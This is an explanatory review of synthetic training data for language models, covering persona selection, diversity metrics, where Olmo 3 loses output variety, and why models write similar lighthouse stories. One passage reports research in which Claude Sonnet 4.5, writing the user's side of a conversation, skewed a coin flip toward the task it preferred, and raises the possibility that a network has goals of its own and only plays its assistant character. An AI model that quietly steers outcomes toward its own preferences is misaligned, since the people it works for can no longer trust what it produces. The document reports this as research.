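# Varied and atypical synthetic training data and its effects on language model personas

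## Synthetic data, personas and the dispute over atypical examples

Synthetic data is training text written by a language model rather than a person. Developers use it to train other language models, or later versions of the same one, because they can specify what it contains, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, conversations with a patient assistant, or stories about an AI that behaves well. They use some of this text to teach skills and some to teach a persona, the character that a model presents across conversations, meaning its traits, values, tone and habits of reasoning. Researchers disagree about how varied such text should be and how far it should depart from what a model would write by default.

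The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that it used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to pretrain a family of six open models. The team warns that synthetic text at that scale easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns, and says that diversity became the main constraint on the design of its data.

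### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous stage produced. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The data for every stage is public, so the family is a convenient example of the usual order.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in text drawn largely from web crawls and similar sources, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not yet keep to one character. Pretraining data can also include synthetic text. The K2 Team added reasoning traces for 250 million mathematics problems because people seldom write out their reasoning in full.

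Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective dataset, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but it mainly means training on document-style text after pretraining and before the model learns to chat. Ettinger and colleagues also mixed instructions and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's midtraining data to prepare the model for later stages. About 80% of Solar Open's midtraining data was synthetic, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Developers can also use this stage to insert generated articles, stories or posts that describe a fact or a character, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).

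Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches the model to imitate example responses, usually in a chat format. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) observe from their work on NVIDIA's models that these examples are now mostly synthetic.

Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model towards the one that human raters or a scoring model prefer. Language models usually write both responses, so this stage uses synthetic text even when people judge them.

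Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own outputs. A checker or a scoring model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Other models help mainly by writing and selecting the tasks. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, discarded prompts that their model already solved too often to learn from. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the compute used for that filtering and for generating SFT and preference data at about 4.9 million GPU hours in total.

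SFT, preference tuning and RL make up post-training, and their order varies. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist versions with RL, merged them, and then ran a final round of SFT.

### Personas and the selection hypothesis

Pretraining text contains many voices. To predict the next line of a forum quarrel, a speech or a novel, a model has to capture something of how the speaker thinks and writes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, builds on this observation to explain AI assistants. It proposes that a model learns many characters in pretraining (real people, fictional ones, earlier AI systems), and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant.

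The formal version of *the persona selection model* treats pretraining as teaching a probability distribution over personas, and each post-training example as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Each example shifts weight toward the personas more likely to give that response. Suppose a base model gives equal weight to a candid Assistant and a flattering one, and the developer trains it on a response that names the weaknesses in a user's business plan. If the candid character would respond that way 80% of the time and the flattering one 20% of the time, the weight on the candid character rises from 50% to 80%, and to 94% after a second such example. Training on a correct answer about the capital of Norway would leave the weights unchanged, since both characters would answer the same way. If the account is right, an example affects the Assistant's character only to the extent that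 the candidate personas would respond to it differently.

This is a hypothesis, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete it is. In their account, post-training still leaves a distribution over personas rather than a single coherent one, and the context of a conversation can shift that distribution. They also do not claim that post-training teaches nothing new.

Research on model internals partly supports the idea that post-training selects a ready-made character from pretraining. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in pretraining still change the behaviour of the finished, post-trained model. Post-training therefore seems to reuse representations of traits from pretraining, but this does not show that it selects a whole character. Later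 training clearly matters too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model given text about the intended persona throughout pretraining scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values before any post-training, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference well within chance. Most of the gap between the two appeared only after SFT.

A deeper question is whether the character accounts for everything the system does. At one extreme, the network is a neutral engine that simulates the Assistant; at the other, it has goals of its own and only plays the part. Networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL without any human characters to draw on, and Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training would leave more room for behaviour that doesn't come from a character. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would assign either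 a task the model tends to choose in tests or one it tends to avoid. The model completed the message so that the coin assigned the preferred task 88% of the time and the avoided task 1% of the time, whereas its base model typically chose the two about equally often. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text the model was writing as the user. Marks and colleagues do not think observations like this settle the question.

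### Why generated text is typical

Text is typical if a generating model or a human population is likely to produce it by default, and atypical if they are unlikely to. The same text can be typical of one and atypical of the other. For example, a misspelt, half-finished question is typical of people but may be quite atypical of a model that writes tidy dialogues.

A language model generates text by sampling one token at a time from its predicted probabilities. Likely continuations come up often, so a thousand requests for "a conversation with a user" will mostly return similar conversations. Preference tuning can make the outputs even more alike. Human raters tend to prefer responses that are already likely under the base model, even when the answers are equally correct, and a scoring model that learned their choices perfectly would have the same bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and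 Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) takes this explanation from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt asked for a random pick among equal options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the leading option's raw score was over 14 nats higher than its rival's, which means odds of more than a million to one (e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million). Researchers call this concentration on a few answers mode collapse. It is common but not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports models whose output is more diverse than the text they should match, and the direction of the error depends on the model and the dataset.

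The loss gets worse if each generation of models trains only on the output of the last. Variance shrinks towards zero and whole groups of cases vanish, probably the under-represented ones first. Training is much more stable when the generated text is added to the original human text rather than replacing it, according to research reviewed in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026).

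### Coverage and density matching

A developer who wants something other than the default can aim for density matching or coverage. Density matching means including each kind of case as often as it occurs in life, while coverage means including as wide a range of cases as possible, however rare each one is. Suppose a developer is generating 100 users for an assistant to talk to, and one in 100 real users would be hostile. Density matching would produce one hostile user, while a developer aiming for coverage might write ten, including a sarcastic one, a threatening one, and one who starts out friendly and turns hostile.

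Simple sampling guarantees neither. If each user has a 1% chance of being hostile, a batch of 100 users contains no hostile users about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the generating model produces hostile users at a tenth of that rate, the figure rises to about 90%.

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, argue for coverage when developers build simulated populations to stress-test AI products, because rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the worst failures and a density-matched population contains very few of them. They add that a population with full coverage can always be re-sampled to produce a density-matched one. If ten of 100 simulated users are hostile but only one in 100 real users is, the developer can give each hostile user a weight of 0.1 and each of the others a weight of 1.1. Re-sampling a density-matched population does not produce full coverage,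 since copying its single hostile user ten times adds no new kind of hostility.

Some persona populations are built for simulation. Using them for training adds a complication, because a model can also learn from the proportions in its training data. If ten in every hundred users in the data are hostile, the model may become guarded with everyone. Developers can correct for this by re-weighting the data, but only if they know the real frequencies, which may not exist for an AI system's behaviour in new settings.

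### Three kinds of variety

A dataset can vary in the situations it contains, in its wording and format, and in the character it shows. For example, a developer might want an assistant that admits its mistakes. The situations vary if the assistant makes mistakes while helping with a student's homework, running an unattended coding job and advising a frightened parent. The wording and format vary if the examples include terse chats, long emails, terminal logs and third-person stories. The character varies if the assistant admits its mistakes in some examples and hides them in others.

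The developer will usually want plenty of the first two and little of the third. Under the selection hypothesis, mixed evidence about the Assistant leaves several personas plausible, and the conversation then determines which one appears. A steady character can still behave differently across situations, just as a person speaks differently to a grieving stranger and to a colleague with a broken build. The data can also include rude users and fictional villains, so long as the Assistant stays recognisable.

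Different kinds of variety require different methods. To vary situations, the K2 Team built a pipeline that samples and combines independent attributes of a prompt, or "diversity knobs". Ten knobs with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, although a generator may still produce similar text for many of them. To vary format, Singhal and colleagues collected records of AI agents at work from more than ten scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools, because training on records from a single scaffold transfers poorly to others.

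An atypical character also differs from a varied one. Marks and colleagues want some training data to show traits that are rare in people and in fiction, such as comfort with being turned off or with having no lasting memory. Pretraining data contains few examples of such a character. A dataset could portray it with complete consistency and still be full of atypical text.

### The dispute

One argument for atypical data is that it covers unusual situations that typical examples leave out, where a model would otherwise fall back on habits from pretraining. Unusual combinations also break accidental correlations. For example, if every rude user in a dataset asks about law and every polite one about cooking, the model may learn to tie its manner to the topic. Deliberate sampling can restore rare cases that ordinary generation drops. Another argument is that developers who rely on similar generators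 and prompts will end up with models that sound alike, and less typical data could make those models more distinct.

Sceptics worry that a few strange examples can have a disproportionate influence, because training changes a model most where it predicts badly. Such examples can also look fabricated, in which case the model may learn how to behave in staged scenes and little about real use. Their quality tends to be lower, because a generator makes more mistakes and contradicts itself more when it writes text unlike its usual output. Strange situations also tend to produce strange responses, which can make the character that the developer meant to teach less distinct or turn it into a different one.

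## How diversity is measured in data and in model output

Whether one dataset is more diverse than another depends on what a researcher measures. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates variety (how many categories a dataset contains) from balance (how evenly the examples fall across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). A dataset of 99 conversations with polite users and one with a hostile user has two categories and very poor balance, and its disparity depends on how much the hostile conversation differs from the others. Most measures mix these components, and none of the 21 that Su and colleagues tested responded to one component alone.

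### Words and phrases

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has five distinct words out of six, which gives 0.83. Distinct-n is the same ratio computed over n-grams, which are sequences of n words.

Both ratios fall as texts get longer, because writers keep reusing common words and phrases. A set of long answers will therefore look less diverse than a set of short ones on the same subject. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a corrected version called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce:

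EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Here U is the number of distinct n-grams, T is the total number, and V is the vocabulary size. The correction is small for short texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 1,000 n-grams, random draws would give about 995 distinct ones, so EAD is almost the same as the plain ratio U/T.

Compression ratio is the size of a dataset in bytes divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. These programs replace repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so a dataset built from one template shrinks a lot and has a high ratio. The calculation takes little compute and detects long stretches of boilerplate. However, gzip only searches the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words of English. If two identical documents are further apart than that, the second counts as new text, so shuffling a dataset can change its ratio.

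Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation metric that scores a translation by how many of its n-grams also occur in reference translations. Self-BLEU scores each text in a collection using all the others as references, then averages the results. A high score means low diversity. Each added text gives the others more phrases to overlap with, so the score tends to rise with the size of the collection even if the writing is no more repetitive.

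All of these measures depend on the wording of a text, not its meaning. "She was glad" and "joy filled her" count as different because they share no words. "The assistant told the user the truth" and "the assistant never told the user the truth" count as similar because they share nearly all of their words, even though they describe opposite characters.

### Distances and clusters of meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which converts each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is then a similarity score: 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Mean pairwise distance averages over all pairs of K texts:

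D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The average pairwise distance between embeddings is the most common embedding-based measure of diversity, but it has the serious weakness of rising little when a collection that is already varied becomes more so. If a large collection consists of m equally common groups that have nothing in common, the average distance is about 1 − 1/m, which is 0.50 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Doubling the number of kinds of conversation from four to eight therefore raises the score by only 0.125.

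Su and colleagues tested the measures on collections of 10,000 items in which only variety, balance or disparity changed, in five steps, and checked whether each measure put the steps in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its average rank correlation with the true order fell to about half. An entropy calculated over a graph of the embeddings did best, with an average correlation of 0.88. They advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. Their test covers single sentences, so it doesn't show which measure is best for whole conversations or documents.

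Another approach is to sort the texts into groups by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of texts in each group. Ten stories set in ten different places have an entropy of 2.30 (using natural logarithms). If nine are set in a village and one at sea, the entropy is 0.33. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had a language model label each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as genre, location and main character's name. They then averaged the eight entropies.

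Such a score depends heavily on the labels. If the labelling model writes "forest" for one story and "woods" for another, they count as two different places. The score also doesn't measure how different the groups are from each other, and it misses differences that no label describes. For example, none of the eight story attributes covers whether the narrator is kind or cruel.

### The Vendi score

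Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. To compute the score for n texts, first fill an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair, so that each text has a similarity of 1 with itself. Then divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues, λ. These are never negative and they sum to one, so they behave like shares of the collection's variation along independent directions. The score is

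Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

It equals 1 if all the texts are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar.

Suppose four texts form two pairs of identical texts, and texts from different pairs have similarity s. The similarity matrix then has two rows of (1, 1, s, s) and two rows of (s, s, 1, 1). Divided by four, it has eigenvalues (1 + s)/2, (1 − s)/2, 0 and 0.

If the pairs have nothing in common (s = 0), the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is log 2, and the score is 2.00, meaning the four texts amount to two distinct ones. If s = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score drops to about 1.75.

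Unlike mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score also depends on correlations between features. In the dataset described in the previous section, every rude user asks about law and every polite one asks about cooking. Suppose that two conversations get half a point of similarity for sharing a manner and half a point for sharing a topic. The dataset then has two kinds of conversation and a Vendi score of 2.00. If a developer mixes manner and topic evenly, there are four kinds and the score rises to 2.83. The average similarity is 0.5 in both cases, so mean pairwise distance does not change.

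Rare cases add very little to the Vendi score. A dataset of 99 identical conversations and one completely different one scores only 1.06. If ten of the 100 are the unusual conversation, the score is 1.38. The score therefore rises with balance as well as variety, and a developer who wants coverage should also check directly which rare cases are present. The score also cannot show whether a dataset matches a real population, because the calculation uses no reference data.

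### What distorts the scores

Length affects embeddings as well as word counts. Many embedding models use only the first few hundred tokens of a text, so two long stories that begin alike and then diverge can receive nearly the same vector.

The number of samples limits how high most of these scores can go. For example, the Vendi score of 16 samples cannot exceed 16. Small samples also often miss uncommon answers. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time will be absent from 16 samples about 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶). Comparisons between models or datasets are therefore fair only when the sample sizes match.

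The choice of embedding can change the conclusion. An embedding that assigned a similarity of 0.9 to the two pairs above, perhaps because all four texts were polite emails, would give a Vendi score of 1.22 instead of 1.75. When Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with other embedding models, mean pairwise distance went from weak to reasonable on both variety and balance with one model, and was strong on balance but still weak on variety with another. An embedding built to capture writing style could not detect differences in meaning. This is a problem for persona data because most general-purpose embeddings mainly reflect topic, so they may treat a flattering and a candid answer to the same question as similar.

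Nonsense raises nearly every diversity score, because random strings share no phrases and don't fall into common groups. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures the diversity of model output using prompts that have many good answers. Some ask for randomness, such as the roll of an imaginary 20-sided die, and others leave room for different facts or creative choices. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the researchers annotated 1,100 pairs of responses and then defined a score, distinct-k, as the number of groups formed when equivalent responses among k samples are put together. So ten differently worded poems with the same content could score 1.

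The quality score assumes a user who, after reading each response, asks for another with probability p and otherwise stops. If p is 0.8, the user reaches the fifth response only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so a good answer adds little to the score if it comes after a long run of poor ones.

On these tests, 20 leading models gave much less varied answers than human writers did. Within a family, larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones. Models gave more varied answers when they were asked for new ones and could see their earlier ones, which suggests that repeated sampling from the same prompt understates how varied a model's answers can be.

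### One prompt, many prompts and many models

Diversity in model output can be measured within one prompt, by comparing repeated answers to the same request, or across prompts, by comparing answers to different requests. The two scores can differ. A model might produce ten different plots when asked ten times for a story, yet open every conversation with the same sentence of sympathy. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research in which RL on human preferences reduced both kinds of diversity.

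Synthetic training sets often contain only one response to each prompt, so the next model learns from the variety across prompts. Results from sampling the same prompt repeatedly are only indirect evidence of that variety. They show that a generator has strong habits, but a developer may still get a varied dataset from it by writing sufficiently different prompts.

Diversity can also be compared across models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that models of many families and sizes give highly similar answers to open-ended prompts, and warned of a long-term threat to human creativity. In their best-known example, responses to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters. They concluded that changing prompts or sampling was not enough and that developers needed to change how they train models.

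The evidence for an "artificial hivemind" is weaker than the name suggests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) plotted the metaphors about time, clustered them again and labelled what each one compares time to. Every method contradicted the description of two clusters. The paper also objects that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Much of the measured similarity arose because any two metaphors about time resemble each other more than they resemble, for example, a recipe, although some effect remained. Schaeffer and colleagues found in their own tests that prompting reliably increased diversity, but they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

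Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated over 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. They measured the share of content words that two poems have in common. Poems with the same form and topic shared more words when one model wrote both than when different models did. All the models used "light" in more than 40% of their poems, but Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

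Averages also hid many rare words and rhymes. Every model rhymed thousands of different words, but the most frequent 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of all word occurrences, counting each word once per poem. The figure for a collection of published human poems was 25%, though that collection had only 1,442 poems and the comparison is rough. A model can therefore score low on diversity because it rarely uses some of what it knows, rather than because it lacks the knowledge. In that case, better prompts may bring out some of what it rarely uses.

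### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

None of these comparisons shows at which stage of training the variety disappears. Karouzos and colleagues could investigate this with Olmo 3 because its developers released a version of the model from the end of every stage. They compared 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values, collecting 16 answers per prompt from each model.

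Of the four metrics used, EAD measured diversity of wording, while the Vendi score and the mean pairwise distance between sentence embeddings measured diversity of meaning. The fourth used a classifier trained to recognise whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Its score is 0 when the answers imply one another and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

The models form three lines from the same base model:

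- In the Think line, SFT teaches the model to write out its reasoning (its chain of thought) before answering. It uses about 2.3 million synthetic examples from two teacher models, and preference tuning and RL follow.
- The Instruct line starts from the Think model after SFT and continues with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. It then goes through preference tuning and RL as well.
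- The RL-Zero models skip SFT and preference tuning and go straight to RL. There are six of them, with different kinds of reward.

The table gives the average change in mean pairwise distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | Preference tuning | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
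| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line loses most of its variety during SFT. The Instruct line starts from the Think model, so its figure of −38 combines a loss of 62 points with a later recovery of 24 from training on broader data. Preference tuning then removed almost as much variety as that training had restored. This pattern holds on average, but on two tasks, following formatting instructions and answering difficult requests from real users, the Instruct model had less variety than the Think model after SFT.

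On creative writing, the wording metric, EAD, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the distance between meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model's stories used a wider range of phrases but were more similar in meaning. Some of the rise in EAD may come from base models repeating phrases within a single story, which lowers their score because the metric pools all the phrases in the 16 answers. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective stories to 2.6. A judge model still preferred the final model's stories in more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's.

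#### How much of the loss is errors

A base model gets many problems wrong, and its wrong answers are varied. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct answers only. On instruction following, about 83% of the diversity loss from training remained in this second measurement, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and less than 10% on one set of coding problems. Nearly all the diversity that training removed on those coding problems was therefore among wrong answers.

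The RL-Zero models' high diversity figure needs the same caution, because these models had changed less from the base model in every respect. They kept most of its diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

Diversity among correct solutions can be useful. One RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as diverse. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

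#### Data, weights and format

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep drop in the Think line to its narrow data, which came from only two teachers, and recommend using more source models. The comparison does not isolate the number of teachers, because the Instruct data also contained different tasks and no reasoning, and the model trained on it had already lost much of its variety before this training. Both lines ended at a similar level, so in this model family broader data affected when variety was lost more than how much remained.

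Springer and colleagues ran a more controlled test of data composition on short stories. They kept the training set at about 200,000 examples and varied only whether it covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more topics wrote stories on a wider range of topics. This supports the claim that narrow data causes narrow output, at least for topics.

Writing out a chain of thought could also reduce diversity, if it leads the model to the same answer each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning block. On 12 of the 15 tasks, the final model's diversity rose or fell by less than 0.06. They conclude that the loss of diversity is in the weights and that removing the reasoning recovers none of it.

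The weights seem to account for most of the lost diversity on the other tasks, but the study's results for summaries do not fit that conclusion and leave the question open. Without reasoning, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353. On two sets of news summaries, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167. Quality also fell. On the first news set, the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference in 98% of comparisons with reasoning and 50% without it. Summaries have no checkable answers, so the study cannot show how much of the recovered variety was worth having.

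The study's main measure is also the one that Su and colleagues advise against. Its Vendi scores are computed from the same embeddings, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation. To rule out length as an explanation, Karouzos and colleagues show that tasks with answers of similar length can have very different diversity. But this compares tasks rather than stages of training, so length could still partly explain differences between stages.

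### Larger models and what annotations recover

Springer and colleagues reproduced NoveltyBench's finding about larger models and extended it to more ways of prompting. They asked Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion to write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones, so the gap between base and tuned models widened with size.

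Asking for several stories at once, with an instruction to make them different, narrowed the gap but did not close it. For the Llama models, it also removed most of the decline with model size. As Schaeffer and colleagues found, prompting recovers some variety.

Springer and colleagues' explanation is that larger models fit their training data more closely, so when the SFT data covers a narrow range of subjects, they stay closer to that range. In their experiments, models that predicted the SFT data better wrote less varied stories, as did models trained on more of it. Models learn both how to respond well and what to write about from the data, but a developer may only want them to learn how to respond well.

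Their method separates the two with annotations, which are short tags for features such as topic, location and characters. It works as follows:

1. During pretraining, the model sees tags before each piece of text and learns to predict both, so it learns the wide range of subjects in the pretraining data.
2. During SFT, each response also has tags in front of it, but the model gets no training signal for predicting them. It learns to write a good response for given tags while its habits in choosing tags stay mostly as they were.
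3. When it answers a user, the model generates tags first and then a response that fits them.

In models with 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy of the stories was 8.56 for the ordinary base model and 6.88 after ordinary SFT. With annotations it was 8.30, so about 85% of the lost entropy was recovered. The recovered share was roughly 73% in the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 56% in the model with 1 billion. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same with and without annotations (62.3% and 62.4% at the largest size).

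Annotations helped little when they were added only during SFT, or when they were used in training but left out during generation. A developer therefore cannot apply the method to a finished base model and expect the same result. Springer and colleagues also have not tested it on models close to the size of current products. Their three models show no clear decline with size after ordinary SFT (6.86, 6.64 and 6.88), so the evidence for that trend comes from the Qwen and Llama families, whose developers may not have tuned every size in the same way.

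Springer and colleagues recommend tagging whatever should vary from one sample to the next. For persona training, a developer could tag the setting, the task and the user's mood but not the assistant's honesty, so that SFT could still make the honesty uniform. Nobody has yet shown that this works. The "persona" attribute in Springer and colleagues' controlled study is a label for the stories and is unrelated to the model's character.

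### Measuring the persona itself

The most direct way to measure a trait is to ask for behaviour that would reveal it and grade the result. To measure candour, for example, a researcher writes a description of the trait and questions that test it, such as requests for feedback on a poor business plan. An LLM judge then scores each answer from 0 to 100. This takes little enough work to repeat for dozens of traits. However, judges have biases, such as favouring longer answers and text that resembles their own, so researchers need to compare a sample of the scores with human ratings. Obvious test questions may also bring out better behaviour than ordinary use does.

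An average score can hide an unstable character. Suppose two assistants both average 70 for candour, but one scores close to 70 everywhere while the other scores 95 when reviewing code and 45 when talking to someone who is upset. To tell them apart, a researcher has to sample several answers in each of many contexts, then measure variation between contexts separately from variation within them. Variation between contexts suggests that the character changes with the situation, while variation within one context suggests that it is unstable even when the situation stays the same. Some traits should vary. An assistant ought to be gentler with someone who is upset, so a good rating scale for candour has to distinguish gentleness from concealment.

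Both of these methods need a trained model, but researchers can use persona vectors to estimate a dataset's effect before training on it. To find the vector for flattery, a researcher has the model answer the same questions with instructions to flatter and with instructions not to. The vector v is the model's average internal activity at one layer during the flattering answers minus the average during the others.

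The researcher then passes each training example through the model, lets the model write its own answer to the same prompt, and compares the two:

shift = (1/n) × Σ (h(data answer) − h(own answer)) · v / |v|

Here h is the average activity over an answer, and the dot product of h and v, divided by the length of v, measures how far h points in the direction of flattery. A large positive result predicts that training on the dataset will make the model more flattering. Some prompts would lead any assistant to flatter, and subtracting the value for the model's own answer removes this effect. The same calculation on single examples can identify the ones most likely to cause the change.

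The prediction covers only traits that someone has built a vector for, so a dataset could change the model's character in ways no one thought to check. It also relies on the model from before training and assumes that each vector still represents the same trait afterwards. The earlier finding that vectors from early in pretraining still work on the finished model gives that assumption some support. Researchers still need to rate the trained model's behaviour to check the prediction.

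A diversity score cannot replace any of these measures, because it does not distinguish desirable differences from undesirable ones. An assistant that lies in half of its conversations would probably score higher for diversity than one that never lies. If a developer rewrote every answer in a varied dataset to flatter the user, the topics and phrasing could stay just as diverse while the projection onto the flattery vector rose sharply.

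The Olmo 3 results show this ambiguity. On questions about contested values, the final Think model scored 1.04 on the contradiction scale and the final Instruct model scored 0.95. The Think model's answers to the same question therefore contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot determine whether this reflects a real range of positions or incoherence. A developer trying to teach a model one steady character needs to know which it is, and has to read the answers to find out.

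## Why four models write the same lighthouse story

Short stories are an especially clear example of how similarly models from different developers can answer an open request. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five versions of the request "write a story", none of which named a subject. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model. Each model answered each version 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories in total. The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of them and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

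To measure the overlap, Hamilton and Mimno had a small language model extract the first names, professions and settings from every story. They kept words that at least half of the models used, which left 663 after some cleaning. For each category, they added words in order from most to least common and tracked the share of stories containing at least one of them. The share climbs steeply and then levels off, and they used a statistical method called changepoint analysis to find where the curve bends. The words before the first bend are the core vocabulary: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one setting, the lighthouse. At least one of these 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories, and 98% contain either a core word or one of the next 50.

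IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026) misstates the 88.3% figure as the share of stories that feature a lighthouse keeper named Elias Thorne. About three-quarters of the stories don't mention an Elias. Hamilton and Mimno also chose the 11 words because they were common in these stories, which partly explains why the figure is so high. The stories are still far more repetitive than human writing. "Lighthouse" appears in only 0.09% of 272,600 amateur stories from a Reddit writing forum.

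The four models also differ more than the totals show. Gemini uses "Elias" most, at 10,752 times per million words, compared with about 900 for GPT and Olmo and 9 for Claude. GPT uses "Mara" more often than "Elias", and Olmo uses "Elara" more often. All four often write about lighthouses, Claude most of all. Hamilton and Mimno say that larger models from the same families and more complex prompts give similar results, but they publish no figures for either.

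### Tracing the words to training data

If the models were imitating human fiction, the core words should be common in it. Hamilton and Mimno counted them in 2,700 novels published from 2007 to 2021 and in the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is public. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Web fiction in pretraining | Stories in post-training |
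|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The name "Elias" appears about 900 times as often in the generated stories as in the novels, and 46 times as often as in the post-training stories. The lighthouse story is therefore typical of these models but not of human writers, and it isn't common even in the examples used to train Olmo 3 to answer requests.

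Hamilton and Mimno identified 78,958 stories in the post-training data and found a core word in 3,053 of them, which they give as 3.8%. The rate was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the RL data. The SFT data still contained the most core stories because it had far more stories, with 2,092 compared with 548 in the preference data and 370 in the RL data. These counts are approximate because an automatic classifier picked out the stories, and in a test on other texts about a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were not fiction.

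Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small number of stories disproportionately influenced what Olmo 3 writes. This would support the sceptics' worry that a few unusual examples can change a model a lot. But nobody has retrained Olmo 3 without those stories, so it might have written about lighthouses anyway.

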